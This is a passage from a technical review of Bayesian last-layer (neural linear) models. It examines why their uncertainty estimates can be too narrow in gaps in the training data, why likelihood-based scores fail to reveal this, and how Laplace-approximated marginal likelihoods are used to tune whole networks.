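The error persists through several versions of the work. The minus sign is already in Ober and Rasmussen's appendix. The workshop paper uses the same formula and states the result as a theorem, without assuming that ΦᵀΦ is invertible. Lorsung's thesis repeats the claim, the proof and the sign, and adds the assumption at the start of the proof. The revised paper moves the assumption into the proposition but does not change the argument.

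Fiedler and Lucia (2023), in *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer*, give the formula with the correct sign. They fit θ and both variances by maximising the marginal likelihood, with no weight penalty. To avoid computing a matrix inverse during training, they put a single fitted value of the last-layer weights back into the objective and prove that this leaves the optimum unchanged. The resulting objective looks much like the one used in MAP training, except that it keeps the determinant, which stops the features from growing when α and σ² are fixed. The proof of the proposition omits this term.

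The sign may also affect the experiments. If Thakur and colleagues' code used the printed formula, their plots for marginal likelihood training would show the results of a different objective, one that rewards large features. The plots don't show which formula the code used. Neither their plots for MAP training nor the argument that a penalty removes features confined to the gap involves this formula.

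## From a narrow prior to confident predictions where there are no data

Once training has fixed θ, α and σ², the neural linear model's prediction at any input x has an exact variance:

σ² + φ(x)ᵀVφ(x)

Here V is the posterior covariance of the last-layer weights. The first term is the observation noise, which is the same everywhere. The second is the epistemic variance, which should be larger in a gap in the training data. The targets influence the features during training, but after that the width of the band depends only on the features of x and of the training inputs.

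### Directions that the data leave undetermined

The L features of an input are the coordinates of a point in an L-dimensional space. The matrix ΦᵀΦ has L perpendicular axes in that space. Let sᵢ be the sum of the training points' squared coordinates along axis i, and let cᵢ(x) be the coordinate of φ(x) along the same axis. Then

φ(x)ᵀVφ(x) = Σᵢ αcᵢ(x)² × σ²/(σ² + αsᵢ)

The factor αcᵢ(x)² is the prior variance that axis i contributes at x, and the fraction is the share of it that remains after conditioning on the data. With α = 1 and σ² = 9, all of it remains if sᵢ = 0, half if sᵢ = 9, and 1% if sᵢ = 891.

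Epistemic uncertainty is therefore high only where an input uses a direction that the training inputs hardly use. A network may have dozens of such directions and still make confident predictions in the gap, if inputs there don't use them either.

At a training input, the epistemic variance is always below σ², because the observation there is enough by itself to reduce it below that level. The average over the training inputs is σ²ν/N, where ν is MacKay's effective number of well-determined weights. For the Cubic Gap networks, with 51 random weights and 100 data points, this average is at most 4.6, or a standard deviation of 2.1.

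In a ReLU network, this limit can extend across the gap. If no feature bends between the innermost training inputs on the two sides, φ(x) moves in a straight line from its value at one input to its value at the other. The epistemic standard deviation is a convex function of φ(x), so along this line it can't exceed the larger of its two end values. It therefore stays below the noise level of 3 across the whole gap, however large α is. On Thakur and colleagues' second dataset, the band there would need to be about 20. A weight penalty makes too narrow a band more likely.

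Beyond the outermost training inputs, however, straight features keep growing with distance, and the epistemic standard deviation eventually grows in proportion. A model can therefore show suitably high uncertainty outside the range of the data and still be overconfident between two clusters.

### The cubic feature

The simplest case is a prior with x³ as its only feature. For 100 inputs drawn from the two clusters, the sum of x⁶ is about 116,000 on average. With σ² = 9 and α = 1, the posterior standard deviation of the weight is √(9/116,000), or 0.0088, so the epistemic standard deviation at x is 0.0088|x|³. The first row of the table gives the result.

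| Epistemic standard deviation at x = | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ only | 0 | 0.009 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 1.90 |
| x³ and a constant | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.92 |
| x³, a constant and a gap feature | 20.0 | 10.0 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.92 |

The model's uncertainty is lowest inside the gap, where it has no data. At x = 1 it is 27 times smaller than at x = 3, in the middle of a cluster. Adding an intercept raises the uncertainty in the gap to about 0.3, still lower than in the clusters. The third row adds the feature from the previous section that rises to 20 in the middle of the gap and is zero at every training input.

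The confidence in the first row would be justified if we knew the true curve was a multiple of x³, because the data on either side would then determine it everywhere. But the model would give almost the same band for the second dataset, whose curve is 19.5 above the cubic at x = 0.15. That is 6.5 times the predictive standard deviation there, including noise.

This can happen even if the learned feature is not exactly x³. In the rank-one prior that maximises the marginal likelihood, the single feature is proportional to the targets, so it has opposite signs in the two clusters. A ReLU network is continuous, so the feature must equal zero at some point in the gap, and the epistemic variance there is exactly zero.

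Even a feature that varies in the gap loses much of its effect if it extends into the clusters. Widening the gap feature so that it reaches zero at −2.5 and 2.5 gives it s = 133. Considered on its own, it keeps only 9/142 of its prior variance, and its contribution at x = 0 falls from 20 to 5.

A missing direction also limits what the model can learn later. Given new observations in the gap, it could only rescale x³. Thakur and colleagues tested this on their second dataset by training networks on the two clusters, freezing the features and refitting the last layer to data from the gap. Features from ordinary neural linear training adapted poorly, even when the network had more features.

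### Gaps in real datasets

To test regression with several inputs, Thakur and colleagues adapted a procedure from *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong et al., 2019). They used three regression datasets from the UCI repository, on yacht hydrodynamics, concrete strength and Boston house prices. For each test they sorted the data by one input and removed the middle third. They chose inputs that correlate strongly with the target, because a gap in an irrelevant input should not make a model's predictions more uncertain. They then split the remaining data ten times into training, validation and test sets.

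The table shows the percentage by which the average epistemic standard deviation was higher in the gap than on test data outside it, and its standard deviation over the ten splits. The ensemble is an ordinary deep ensemble, and LUNA is Thakur and colleagues' own method, which encourages varied features.

| Dataset and input | Neural linear | Gaussian process | Ensemble | LUNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
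| Yacht, Froude number | +24 ± 17 | +72 ± 20 | +27 ± 12 | +59 ± 37 |
| Concrete, cement | −6 ± 4 | +76 ± 15 | +121 ± 27 | +56 ± 29 |
| Concrete, superplasticizer | +5 ± 6 | +119 ± 20 | +163 ± 27 | +416 ± 198 |
| Boston, rooms per dwelling | −7 ± 4 | −16 ± 7 | −6 ± 11 | −11 ± 5 |
| Boston, lower-status population | −6 ± 8 | −2 ± 9 | +19 ± 11 | +29 ± 18 |
| Boston, pupil–teacher ratio | −4 ± 6 | +18 ± 13 | +40 ± 16 | +61 ± 45 |

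The neural linear model was clearly more uncertain in the gap only on the yacht data. The ensemble and LUNA were more uncertain in the gap by at least one standard deviation in five of the six tests, and the Gaussian process was in four.

The formula printed in the paper can't have produced these figures. It divides the difference by the uncertainty in the gap, so its result can never exceed 100%, but four values in the table do. Thakur and colleagues presumably divided by the uncertainty outside the gap. In that case, +416% means LUNA was about five times as uncertain in the gap as outside it. On the same scale, the model with x³ as its only feature would score −93% on the Cubic Gap data.

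The baseline score for a model without in-between uncertainty should be below zero. Ordinary linear regression is most certain near the average of its training inputs, and removing the middle third leaves the gap there. If the inputs were independent and evenly spread, linear regression would score about −5% on the concrete data, which has 8 inputs, and −3% on the Boston data, which has 13. Real inputs are correlated, so these values are only a guide. But in five of the six tests, the neural linear model's scores are close to those expected from a model with no in-between uncertainty.

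A low score is a failure only if the model predicts worse inside the gap than outside it. On the concrete data with superplasticizer removed, the neural linear model's typical error rose 84%, from 4.60 outside the gap to 8.47 inside it, but its epistemic uncertainty rose only 5%. With cement removed instead, the error rose 32% and the uncertainty fell. The model was clearly overconfident in both cases. In the three Boston tests, however, the error changed by less than 7%, so there was little reason for the uncertainty to rise. This may also be why the Gaussian process's uncertainty did not increase in two of them.

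High uncertainty in the gap did not make the predictions there more accurate. With superplasticizer removed, LUNA had a typical error of 10.13 in the gap, higher than the neural linear model's 8.47 and the ensemble's 7.49. Its uncertainty did increase greatly there, as it should.

The experiment's implications for the marginal likelihood are less clear, because Thakur and colleagues don't state which objective they used for the neural linear model. It was probably MAP, the usual choice. They tuned γ between 0.01 and 100, which rules out unpenalised maximum likelihood. They report no separate results for marginal likelihood training on these datasets, so their evidence about that objective comes from the one-dimensional plots.

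The variance formula is the same for all three objectives, so features that lack the necessary directions lead to the same overconfidence however the network learned them. But the experiment doesn't show how often marginal likelihood training produces such features on real data.

### Uncertainty about the features themselves

The neural linear model can also be overconfident because it keeps only one feature map, which is a separate problem from having a narrow set of features. Suppose two maps are equally plausible after seeing the data. One has the single feature x³, and the other the single feature x³ + 20 exp(−x²) sin(10x). Each gives a very narrow band at x = 0.15, but their predictions there differ by 19.5. Averaging over both gives an epistemic standard deviation of about 9.8.

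In general, the epistemic variance is the variance within each feature map, averaged over feature maps, plus the variance of the mean prediction across feature maps. Fitting a single θ removes the second term, whether the objective is the marginal likelihood or MAP.

In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) study this second part by giving θ a prior on a finite list of settings. The last layer keeps its Gaussian prior, so the posterior predictive is exactly a mixture of Gaussians, one for each setting. Each setting's weight is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood.

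In their first experiment, they drew 200,000 settings at random for networks with one hidden layer. With 10 inputs, up to 98% of the settings received a non-negligible weight, which they defined as more than one in a million. With more inputs, a single setting often dominated when the number of training points was close to the number of features. A random sample may miss the best settings, so in a second experiment they constructed settings with a high marginal likelihood.

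For this, they started from the rank-one covariance that is optimal for unrestricted features. They conjectured that the best version for ReLU features replaces the negative entries of yyᵀ with zeros.

Fisher and Marzouk then built 1,000 settings with this covariance. All had the same training error and marginal likelihood but gave different predictions at new inputs. The spread of these predictions did not shrink when the numbers of inputs, features and training points grew in proportion.

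The inputs were random numbers and the settings were constructed by hand, so some of the settings might be very improbable under an ordinary prior on the weights. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much uncertainty real networks lose by keeping one feature map. But it confirms that the marginal likelihood can be the same for maps that differ greatly away from the data. The model then predicts with the map found in training and includes no uncertainty about that choice.

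The two problems have different remedies. Averaging over many narrow feature maps can restore uncertainty in a gap in the data, as in the example with two curves. A single map can also restore it if it has enough varied features, because the random last layer can then combine them into many different functions.

### Comparing the last layer with the whole network

In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Joseph Wilson and colleagues (a different group from the one that introduced deep kernel learning) studied whether one feature map is enough in practice. They trained each network in the ordinary way, then built a last-layer approximation and a linear approximation in all the weights around the fitted weights. Only the latter allows for small changes in the features.

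The whole-network version was no better on the regression tasks. The last-layer version had the better average test log-likelihood on seven of the nine datasets, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Both methods were also tested on eight combinations of image dataset and network, using predictive variance to detect wrong predictions and unfamiliar images. The average difference between the methods was only about 1%, but some individual differences were larger. With a small network trained on pictures of clothing, the whole-network version scored 0.946 at recognising unfamiliar images and the last-layer version scored 0.887, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a larger network trained on CIFAR-100, the last-layer version scored 0.838 against 0.792.

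They also tested GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, on classifying film reviews. The scores for detecting its mistakes were 0.842 for the whole network and 0.823 for the last layer, a difference within the variation between runs. Using only the last layer took about a tenth of the time and less than a third of the memory.

These regression tests used random splits, so the test inputs came from the same regions as the training inputs rather than from gaps in the training data. Wilson and colleagues also tuned the overall scale of each method's variance on validation data, so a last layer whose uncertainty was too small everywhere would have been corrected before the test. On the image tasks, the detection scores depend only on which inputs have higher variance, so the overall scale doesn't affect them.

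Wilson and colleagues included a small version of the Cubic Gap problem, in which the last layer gave a wide band. But that version had 50 features and only 20 training points, so the data left at least 30 directions undetermined. In the full problem, the training points outnumber the random weights. They also set the prior scale by hand, using a variance ten times as large for the last layer as for the whole network.

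The variance formula explains why their method can also work with more data. The formula assumes noise-free observations, so uncertainty remains only in directions that the training inputs don't use at all. In exact arithmetic, there may be no such directions once the training points outnumber the features. But Wilson and colleagues found that trained networks have many directions with very small sᵢ. They sample from the posterior by running gradient descent on the last layer from random initial weights, which barely moves the weights along these directions before it stops. The uncertainty in these directions therefore remains, partly because training is short.

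Their theoretical comparison is weaker evidence, because it uses the marginal likelihood as the measure of quality. With many data points, the last layer did worse than the whole network before training but better after it, so Wilson and colleagues attributed its initial disadvantage to the random weights. But the trained network also serves as the prior mean here, and because it fits the targets, the data-fit term goes to zero and only the determinant matters. The whole-network kernel is the last-layer kernel plus contributions from the other layers, so its determinant can never be smaller. Once the residuals vanish, the last layer therefore scores higher simply because it has less variance. Lotfi and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained a prior mean on the marginal likelihood.

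Wilson and colleagues take their results to suggest that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, rather than from the features themselves. But both of their methods start from one trained network, and neither can represent a very different feature map that fits the data equally well. Ensembles can, and they gave the strongest results overall in the image tests, though they required much more computation. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) likewise conclude that the strongest uncertainty estimates come from training several whole networks. But they also rate some single networks designed to preserve distances between inputs among the best at recognising unfamiliar data, so several feature maps aren't always necessary.

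In a more direct comparison on the full Cubic Gap data, Thakur and colleagues found that a linear approximation in all the weights gave a band much like those of the Gaussian process and the fully Bayesian network, while the neural linear model's band was too narrow in the gap. The linear approximation did not work with ReLUs, so they used smooth tanh units for it instead, which may account for part of the difference. They left it out of the tests on real data because its running time grows with the cube of the number of weights.

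## Why likelihood scores do not reveal the failure

With a single input, a plot of a model's predictions shows whether the uncertainty band widens in a gap in the data. This is impractical with ten inputs, so people choose between models by a score, usually the validation log-likelihood. They set aside a random part of the data as a validation set, train on the rest, and keep the model that assigns the highest average log density to the validation targets. But a random validation set comes from the same regions as the training data, so the score gives very little information about predictions anywhere else.

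### Choosing the penalty and the size of the network

Suppose two models with fixed features are fit to the Cubic Gap data. The first has x³ and a constant. The second also has the feature that is zero at every training input and rises to 20 in the middle of the gap. The models make identical predictions throughout both clusters, so they score the same on any validation set from the clusters. But at x = 0, the epistemic standard deviation is 0.29 for the first model and 20 for the second.

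Few features are exactly zero on both clusters. If an extra feature varies on them without improving the fit, the model has one more weight to estimate from noisy data, which lowers its expected score by up to about 1/(2N) per validation point. With N = 100 training points, the model without the feature scores higher on average, but only by up to about 0.005 per point.

Of the two MAP-trained networks from Thakur and colleagues described earlier, only the one with γ = 0 was uncertain in the gap. Their test log-likelihoods were almost the same, with the γ = 10 network scoring slightly higher. Choosing γ by validation likelihood, which is the usual practice, could therefore pick the overconfident network. This is a single pair of networks, and the order could easily have been reversed. But the score also barely separated the ordinary neural linear model from LUNA on six standard datasets, where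 their average test log-likelihoods differed by at most 0.03 on each. When Thakur and colleagues later cut gaps in three of these datasets, LUNA was usually much more uncertain in the gaps than the neural linear model.

The same problem affects the choice of network size. Larger networks gave expressive priors only from some random starts, and validation likelihood can't identify those starts. Thakur and colleagues also say that choosing the architecture by validation likelihood is likely to produce unnecessarily large networks.

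### Ober and Rasmussen's benchmark

Ober and Rasmussen provide the best evidence on real data, because they scored the same kinds of model both on random test sets and in gaps. They used nine regression datasets and networks with one or two hidden layers of 50 units, and compared five approaches:

- an ordinary network with MAP training
- the same network with a Bayesian last layer added after training
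- a network trained on the marginal likelihood with a weight penalty
- a network trained on the marginal likelihood with a prior on the noise variance, whose parameters are fitted together with θ
- the same model, but with the prior's parameters chosen by validation likelihood

Tuning took a lot of computation. For all but the fourth approach, tuning used 50 iterations of Bayesian optimisation on the validation log-likelihood, each of which required training a network. Tuning the fourth involved trying ten learning rates and stopping training early.

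The tuning was necessary because, with plausible default settings, the two-layer penalised model's test log-likelihood on the Boston data fell from −2.80 to −227.87, while its typical error rose only from 3.20 to 3.99. Validation likelihood can therefore detect some overconfidence, but only near the data. A variational approximation over all the weights scored −2.82 on the same data without tuning.

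The gap test used splits from Foong and colleagues in which the test points lie inside a gap in the training set. The validation points came from the training set, so tuning used no information about the gap. The table shows the two-layer models on the datasets where the failures were worst. The ranks are averages over all nine datasets and all ten models, and lower is better.

| Model | Average rank, random splits | Naval, random | Naval, gap | Energy, random | Energy, gap |
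|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 6.87 | 5.70 | −61 | −0.82 | −6.6 |
| MAP, Bayesian last layer | 5.53 | 6.65 | −42 | −0.71 | −5.9 |
| Marginal likelihood, weight penalty | 4.55 | 8.58 | −12,295 | −0.69 | −95.8 |
| Marginal likelihood, fitted noise prior | 3.71 | 8.61 | −5.8 | −0.61 | −4.2 |
| Marginal likelihood, tuned noise prior | 3.29 | 7.96 | −2.3 | −0.54 | −3.9 |

On random splits, the penalised marginal likelihood model had the third-best average rank of the ten, but it was by far the worst in the gaps. On the naval data, it scored 8.58 on random splits, almost the same as the 8.61 of the model with a fitted noise prior. In the gaps, it scored −12,295, while the model with the fitted noise prior scored −5.8. Results varied so much between gaps that the standard error of the −12,295 is more than half its size. Still, an average this low means the model's errors were typically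 around 150 times its predicted standard deviation.

The penalised model's uncertainty estimates failed in the naval gaps, even though its predictions were accurate. Its typical error there was 0.01, compared with 0.03 for MAP with a Bayesian last layer. The noise estimate must have been tiny for the model to score 8.58 on random splits, so even a small error in the gap greatly lowered the score unless the epistemic variance rose there.

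In the gaps, the one-layer model with a tuned noise prior scored higher than the two-layer version on most of the datasets, so Ober and Rasmussen's figures don't quite support their description of the two-layer version as by far the best. MAP with a Bayesian last layer also did better than the two-layer version on several datasets, including concrete and yacht. The noise prior's main advantage was avoiding the collapses on the naval and energy data.

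### Why a good score in a gap can mislead

Ober and Rasmussen took the likelihood scores as evidence that neural linear models can express in-between uncertainty. Thakur and colleagues object that a high likelihood in a gap in the training data doesn't establish this, because the likelihood also depends on what the true function does there.

The two models from the Cubic Gap example show how large this effect can be. The table gives the expected log-likelihood of a new observation at x = 0.15, first for the plain cubic and then for the second dataset, whose curve is 19.5 higher there.

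| True curve | Without the gap feature | With the gap feature |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | −2.5 | −3.9 |
| Cubic plus extra term | −23.5 | −4.4 |

If the true curve is the plain cubic, the overconfident model scores better, although the training data hardly distinguish the two curves.

The objection goes back to Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*. They trained Bayesian networks on data from a scaled-down cubic function, with no training points between −1 and 1. The test points were spread evenly from −4 to 4, so about a quarter of them lay in the gap. They treated the posterior from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method, as correct. Probabilistic backpropagation, a faster approximation, gave the same mean prediction with a much narrower uncertainty band, yet its test log-likelihood was better, at −0.25 compared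 with −0.42 for the correct posterior.

In a second example, the curve oscillated and had only two training points between −2 and 2. There the sampling method scored −1.40 and probabilistic backpropagation scored −106.78. So likelihood scores can reveal overconfidence only where the function departs from the model's prediction.

Thakur and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues for the general claim that log-likelihood doesn't measure how well uncertainty predicts a lack of data. Yao and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether an approximate posterior matches the exact one, and they allow that test likelihood may be a good criterion for choosing between models. In a neural linear model, the posterior over the last layer is already exact, and choosing θ or γ is a choice between models, so their argument doesn't rule out likelihood for this purpose. Their first example still applies, though,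 because a narrow band can score well by luck even when there are test points in the gap.

A wider band can also fail to improve the score if the predictions are worse. On the concrete data with the middle range of superplasticizer removed, the ordinary neural linear model and LUNA had almost equal log-likelihoods in the gap, −4.29 and −4.28, although their epistemic standard deviations were 0.78 and 7.29. LUNA's larger errors cancelled the benefit of its wider band. A Gaussian process scored −3.40, with errors close to those of the neural linear model but an epistemic standard deviation of 6.01.

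### The marginal likelihood as a series of forecasts

The marginal likelihood is itself a score of this kind. Its logarithm is a sum of one-step-ahead terms, like the two calculated earlier for the two-point example:

log p(y) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(y_N | y₁, …, y_{N−1})

Each term is the log density of one target under the posterior predictive given the targets before it.

The order of the points doesn't affect the total. If all the points in the left cluster come first, the first term from the right cluster scores a prediction in a region with no data so far, where a model with a sensibly wide band will usually do better than an overconfident one. So for a prior fixed in advance, the marginal likelihood does test uncertainty away from the data seen so far, but only where data eventually appear, and no term involves an input in the gap.

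Fitting θ weakens even this test. The terms are genuine forecasts only if the model was fixed before the data arrived, and a network trained on all N targets has already used each target it forecasts. In the earlier comparison on the Cubic Gap data, one feature copied the noisy targets. Once the first few points have determined its weight, its forecasts have almost no error, and each scores about half a log unit more than a genuine forecast would on average. These gains add up to its 49.5 log unit advantage over the correct feature.

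The early terms cause a different problem, because they penalise a vague prior even if its posterior soon predicts well. Lotfi and colleagues demonstrate this with sums of sine and cosine waves. They generated 100 noisy points from a nine-frequency model and compared that model with a three-frequency one. The larger model fitted the curve much better, and on average it forecast the next point better after more than 50 points. But its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller model, and the smaller model's remained higher until there were 297 points. A better prior for the larger model, with smaller weights on the higher frequencies, removed the conflict between marginal likelihood and predictive accuracy.

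This is a bias towards underfitting. When thousands of network weights are free, overfitting from copied noise can easily outweigh this bias, but both effects come from the same sum.

### The link to cross-validation

Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that the log marginal likelihood is also a sum of cross-validation scores:

log p(y) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(N)

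S(p) is the average log density of p held-out targets after the prior is updated on the other N − p points, averaged over every possible choice of p points. In the earlier two-point example with α = 0.5, S(1) is −1.23 and S(2) is −1.46. Their sum equals the log marginal likelihood of −2.68, apart from rounding.

The last term, S(N), holds out the whole dataset, so it measures only the prior. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) remarks that it seems odd to consider validation sets this large. Fong and Holmes calculate that a tenth of the terms come from predictions using, on average, less than 5% of the data.

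They show the effect on 100 points from a noisy straight line. With a prior variance of 10,000 on the slope and any higher coefficients, the log marginal likelihood was −158.82 for a constant, −160.81 for a line and −166.93 for a quadratic, so the constant wrongly scored highest. They suggest leaving out the terms that use little data. When they kept only predictions based on at least 10% of the points, the line scored highest for every prior variance they tried.

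The sum includes every way of holding out points, so some terms hold out whole regions, but those terms have almost no weight. If each cluster in the Cubic Gap data has 50 points, there are about 10²⁹ ways to hold out half the dataset, and only two of them hold out exactly one cluster. Cross-validation with random splits will almost never include either of these.

### The conditional marginal likelihood

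Lotfi and colleagues use a similar idea to train models as well as compare them. Their conditional marginal likelihood drops the first m − 1 terms:

log p(y_m, …, y_N | y₁, …, y_{m−1})

This is the ordinary log marginal likelihood of the remaining points, using the posterior after the first m − 1 points as the prior. In the two-point example, conditioning on the first target moves the best α from 0.5 to about 1.3. The score also becomes much less sensitive to a vague prior, falling only from −1.20 at its peak to −1.26 at α = 100.

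In the wave example, Lotfi and colleagues conditioned on about 85 points and report that the larger model now has the higher conditional log marginal likelihood, 28.9 against 11.45. The 28.9 can't be right if the model uses the true noise standard deviation of 0.1, because each point's log density is then at most 1.38, and the 16 remaining points total at most about 22. It also equals the larger model's ordinary log marginal likelihood, so it is probably a copying error. The ranking is still plausible, since the larger model predicts better after 50 points.

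They also trained deep kernels on this objective, conditioning on 90% of the training data in the regression tests. With small training sets, these models predicted test data better than models trained on the ordinary marginal likelihood, but the difference disappeared as the training sets grew. The new objective also helped when they trained on one task and tested on a related one, such as recognising characters from a different collection or estimating head positions in photographs of new people. They attribute the gains to less underfitting and say that the objective doesn't prevent overfitting, because training still fits the withheld points.

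A fixed split may even make overfitting easier in one respect, because the objective doesn't score the fit to the first m − 1 targets. A network only has to copy the noise in the remaining ones.

The conditional marginal likelihood can't detect a failure in a region with no training data either. A feature that is zero at every training input doesn't affect any term of the full marginal likelihood, so it doesn't affect the terms that the conditional version keeps. The conditional version could test uncertainty away from the data if the withheld points all came from one region, but that region would have to be chosen deliberately, since a random split withholds points from everywhere in the data.

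### Measures that can detect the failure

The most direct test is to cut an artificial gap in the data, as Thakur and colleagues did. This requires knowing in advance which inputs affect the target and assuming that the model will behave in the real gaps as it does in the artificial one.

We can use the removed targets to compare the model's errors with its uncertainty. The log-likelihood in the gap combines the two in one number, but it can fail to reveal the problem when the function happens to follow the model's prediction. It is therefore safer to use several gaps and look at errors and uncertainty separately.

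The same test could replace random validation when choosing γ or the size of the network. Ober and Rasmussen's penalised model would probably have failed it on the naval data. The drawback is the computation, since comparing 50 settings with one gap for each of eight inputs takes 400 training runs.

If the inputs at which the model will be used are available, a much quicker check is to compute the epistemic variance φ(x)ᵀVφ(x) at those inputs. This variance doesn't depend on the target at x, so the check requires no new measurements. One has to know which inputs to check, though, and Thakur and colleagues point out that with many inputs people generally don't know where the data-poor regions are. One also needs some idea of how much the function could vary in those regions, since the variance alone doesn't show whether the band is wide enough.

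Another option is to measure the variety of functions a model can produce. LUNA's selection rule does this among models with good validation likelihoods, but it requires deciding beforehand what kind of variety matters.

A reference model, such as a Gaussian process or a network fitted by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, can supply the missing scale for likelihood scores if one trusts its prior. Yao and colleagues designed synthetic data on which their reference model was well calibrated. On these data, likelihood was a reasonable but imperfect indicator of how good the other methods were. Such a test requires knowing the true function, including its values in the gap.

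## Approximate marginal likelihoods for whole networks

Ober's advice to be as Bayesian as possible leads to models in which every weight has a distribution. That leaves only a few quantities to fit by maximising the marginal likelihood, such as the noise variance and the scale of the prior. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and precision λ, which also sets the strength of the penalty on squared weights, usually called weight decay. λ now takes the place of both γ and α.

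Researchers mostly approximate the marginal likelihood of such a model with either Laplace's method, which fits a Gaussian around the trained weights, or a variational lower bound. Errors in both approximations affect the choice of λ and the reported uncertainty.

### The Laplace approximation

Write w for all P weights of the network and ŵ for their fitted values. Laplace's method replaces the log of prior times likelihood with a quadratic that has the same height and curvature at ŵ. The integral over w is then Gaussian, and

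log p(y) ≈ log p(y | ŵ) − (λ/2)‖ŵ‖² + (P/2) log λ − ½ log|H + λI|

Here H is the P × P Hessian of the negative log-likelihood at ŵ. The first term measures the fit, and the second penalises large fitted weights. The last two measure how much narrower the posterior is than the prior, and they sum to −½ Σᵢ log(1 + hᵢ/λ), where hᵢ are the eigenvalues of H. A direction with hᵢ = 99λ lowers the approximate log marginal likelihood by 2.3, while a direction that the data leave undetermined has hᵢ = 0 and contributes nothing. For the last layer of a neural linear model, λ = 1/α and H = ΦᵀΦ/σ², and the formula is exact.

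MacKay used this method on small networks. For a modern network, H is far too large to store, and the true curvature can be negative in some directions. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (Immer, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) uses the Gauss–Newton approximation, which for regression is H = JᵀJ/σ². Each row of J holds the derivatives of one training output with respect to all the weights. Immer and colleagues simplify H further by ignoring the interactions between layers, or everything off the diagonal. They found that diagonal approximations, which MacKay had called "no good", worked well for estimating the evidence, especially in convolutional networks.

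The Gauss–Newton approximation treats the network as linear in its weights near ŵ, with the derivatives as features. The epistemic variance at an input x is therefore J(x)(H + λI)⁻¹J(x)ᵀ, which is the neural linear formula with P derivatives in place of L features. The last layer's features are among those derivatives, so the whole network has at least as many directions of uncertainty. As in the neural linear model, directions that the training inputs don't use keep their prior variance, which is proportional to 1/λ. A badly chosen λ therefore has its full effect where there are no data and much less where there are many.

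### Updating the precision during training

MacKay trained a network, updated the precision and trained again. Immer and colleagues alternate between training and updating within one training run. They train the weights on the penalised loss and, every few epochs (passes through the data), compute H and take up to 100 gradient steps on the Laplace evidence. These steps change the precisions and the noise variance while ŵ stays fixed. Training then continues with the new penalty. Each layer has its own precision, and in their largest networks they tuned about 400 such quantities.

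The weights are trained only on the ordinary penalised loss, so training can't reshape the features to reduce the complexity penalty, as it can in deep kernel learning. The noise variance is also partly protected from collapse. If the network fits all N targets exactly, reducing σ² raises the fit term by (N/2) log(1/σ²), up to a constant. But H grows in proportion to 1/σ², and if the derivatives at the N training inputs are linearly independent, the determinant term falls by the same amount. For fixed weights, the evidence then approaches a finite limit, whereas in the neural linear model it diverged because fewer than N features could reproduce the targets.

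The method of Immer and colleagues matched or beat models tuned by cross-validation on six of eight standard regression datasets. On the energy data, its average negative log-likelihood on test points was 0.55, against 0.82 for the best cross-validated method. It did far worse on the yacht data, one of the two exceptions, scoring 5.89 with the full Gauss–Newton matrix against 1.01 for a cross-validated Laplace approximation. These scores come from the single fitted network, whose predictive variance is σ² at every input, so the 5.89 almost certainly means that the test errors were much larger than the fitted noise. For the same reason, the good scores on the other datasets reflect better weight decay and noise estimates, not epistemic uncertainty.

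The results on images were better. On CIFAR-10, the loop raised the accuracy of a convolutional network from 77.4% to 80.5% and of a residual network (a deeper design with shortcuts between layers) from 83.7% to 86.1%. Training took about twice as long, which is the time cross-validation would need to try two settings. Immer and colleagues then ranked about 40 architectures by their final evidence. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rank correlation with test accuracy was 97%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, it was 69%, and the evidence was often higher for a much smaller network than for a slightly more accurate one.

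The main conceptual objection to this method, given in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), is that it describes a single peak, although the loss of a deep network has many minima. The primer also cites Lotfi and colleagues, who found that the Laplace evidence was a poor guide for choosing between architectures with the same prior variance. This is compatible with the finding of Immer and colleagues, because they tuned each network's precisions before comparing it with others. If a network's prior is unsuitable, its evidence reflects that prior as much as the architecture.

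Immer and colleagues tested one kind of data-poor input. Their CIFAR-10 residual network was better than the baseline at recognising photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. They also showed one-dimensional plots, but they did not remove regions of data from real datasets to create gaps.

### Weights that are not at a minimum

Laplace's method assumes that ŵ minimises the penalised loss. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, point out that this is almost never true, because people train on random minibatches and stop when a validation score stops improving. MacKay's fixed point, λ = ν/‖ŵ‖² in this notation, suggests why this matters. For example, if part of ‖ŵ‖² is left over from the random starting weights, λ comes out too small and the prior too wide. In a one-dimensional example from the paper, the error bars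 were wider than the overall spread of the targets.

Their correction uses the linear approximation to the network. The linear model's penalised loss is convex, so it has a single minimum w*, which ordinary optimisation can find. They keep the derivatives and the curvature from the trained weights but replace ‖ŵ‖² with ‖w*‖² in the evidence. Since w* depends on λ, they alternate between minimising the linear model's loss and maximising the evidence until w* and λ stop changing. They still use the network's own predictions as the predictive mean. Training the network for longer was no substitute for the correction in their tests, since it moved the uncorrected uncertainty further from the corrected version.

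Normalisation layers, which most modern networks contain, cause a second problem. They rescale the signals passing through them to a standard size, so the weights feeding into such a layer can grow or shrink by any factor k without changing the network's output. The penalised loss then has no minimum, because a smaller k always reduces the penalty. The value of k after training depends on details such as the learning rate and the batch size, yet it affects the error bars. The derivatives with respect to these weights are proportional to 1/k, so a precision proportional to 1/k² would cancel the effect. A precision shared with the rest of the network can't adjust in this way, so Antorán and colleagues recommend a separate precision for each normalised group of weights, usually one per layer.

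The table gives the average negative log-likelihood on test data, where lower is better. Within each row the predictive means are the same, so only the variances differ.

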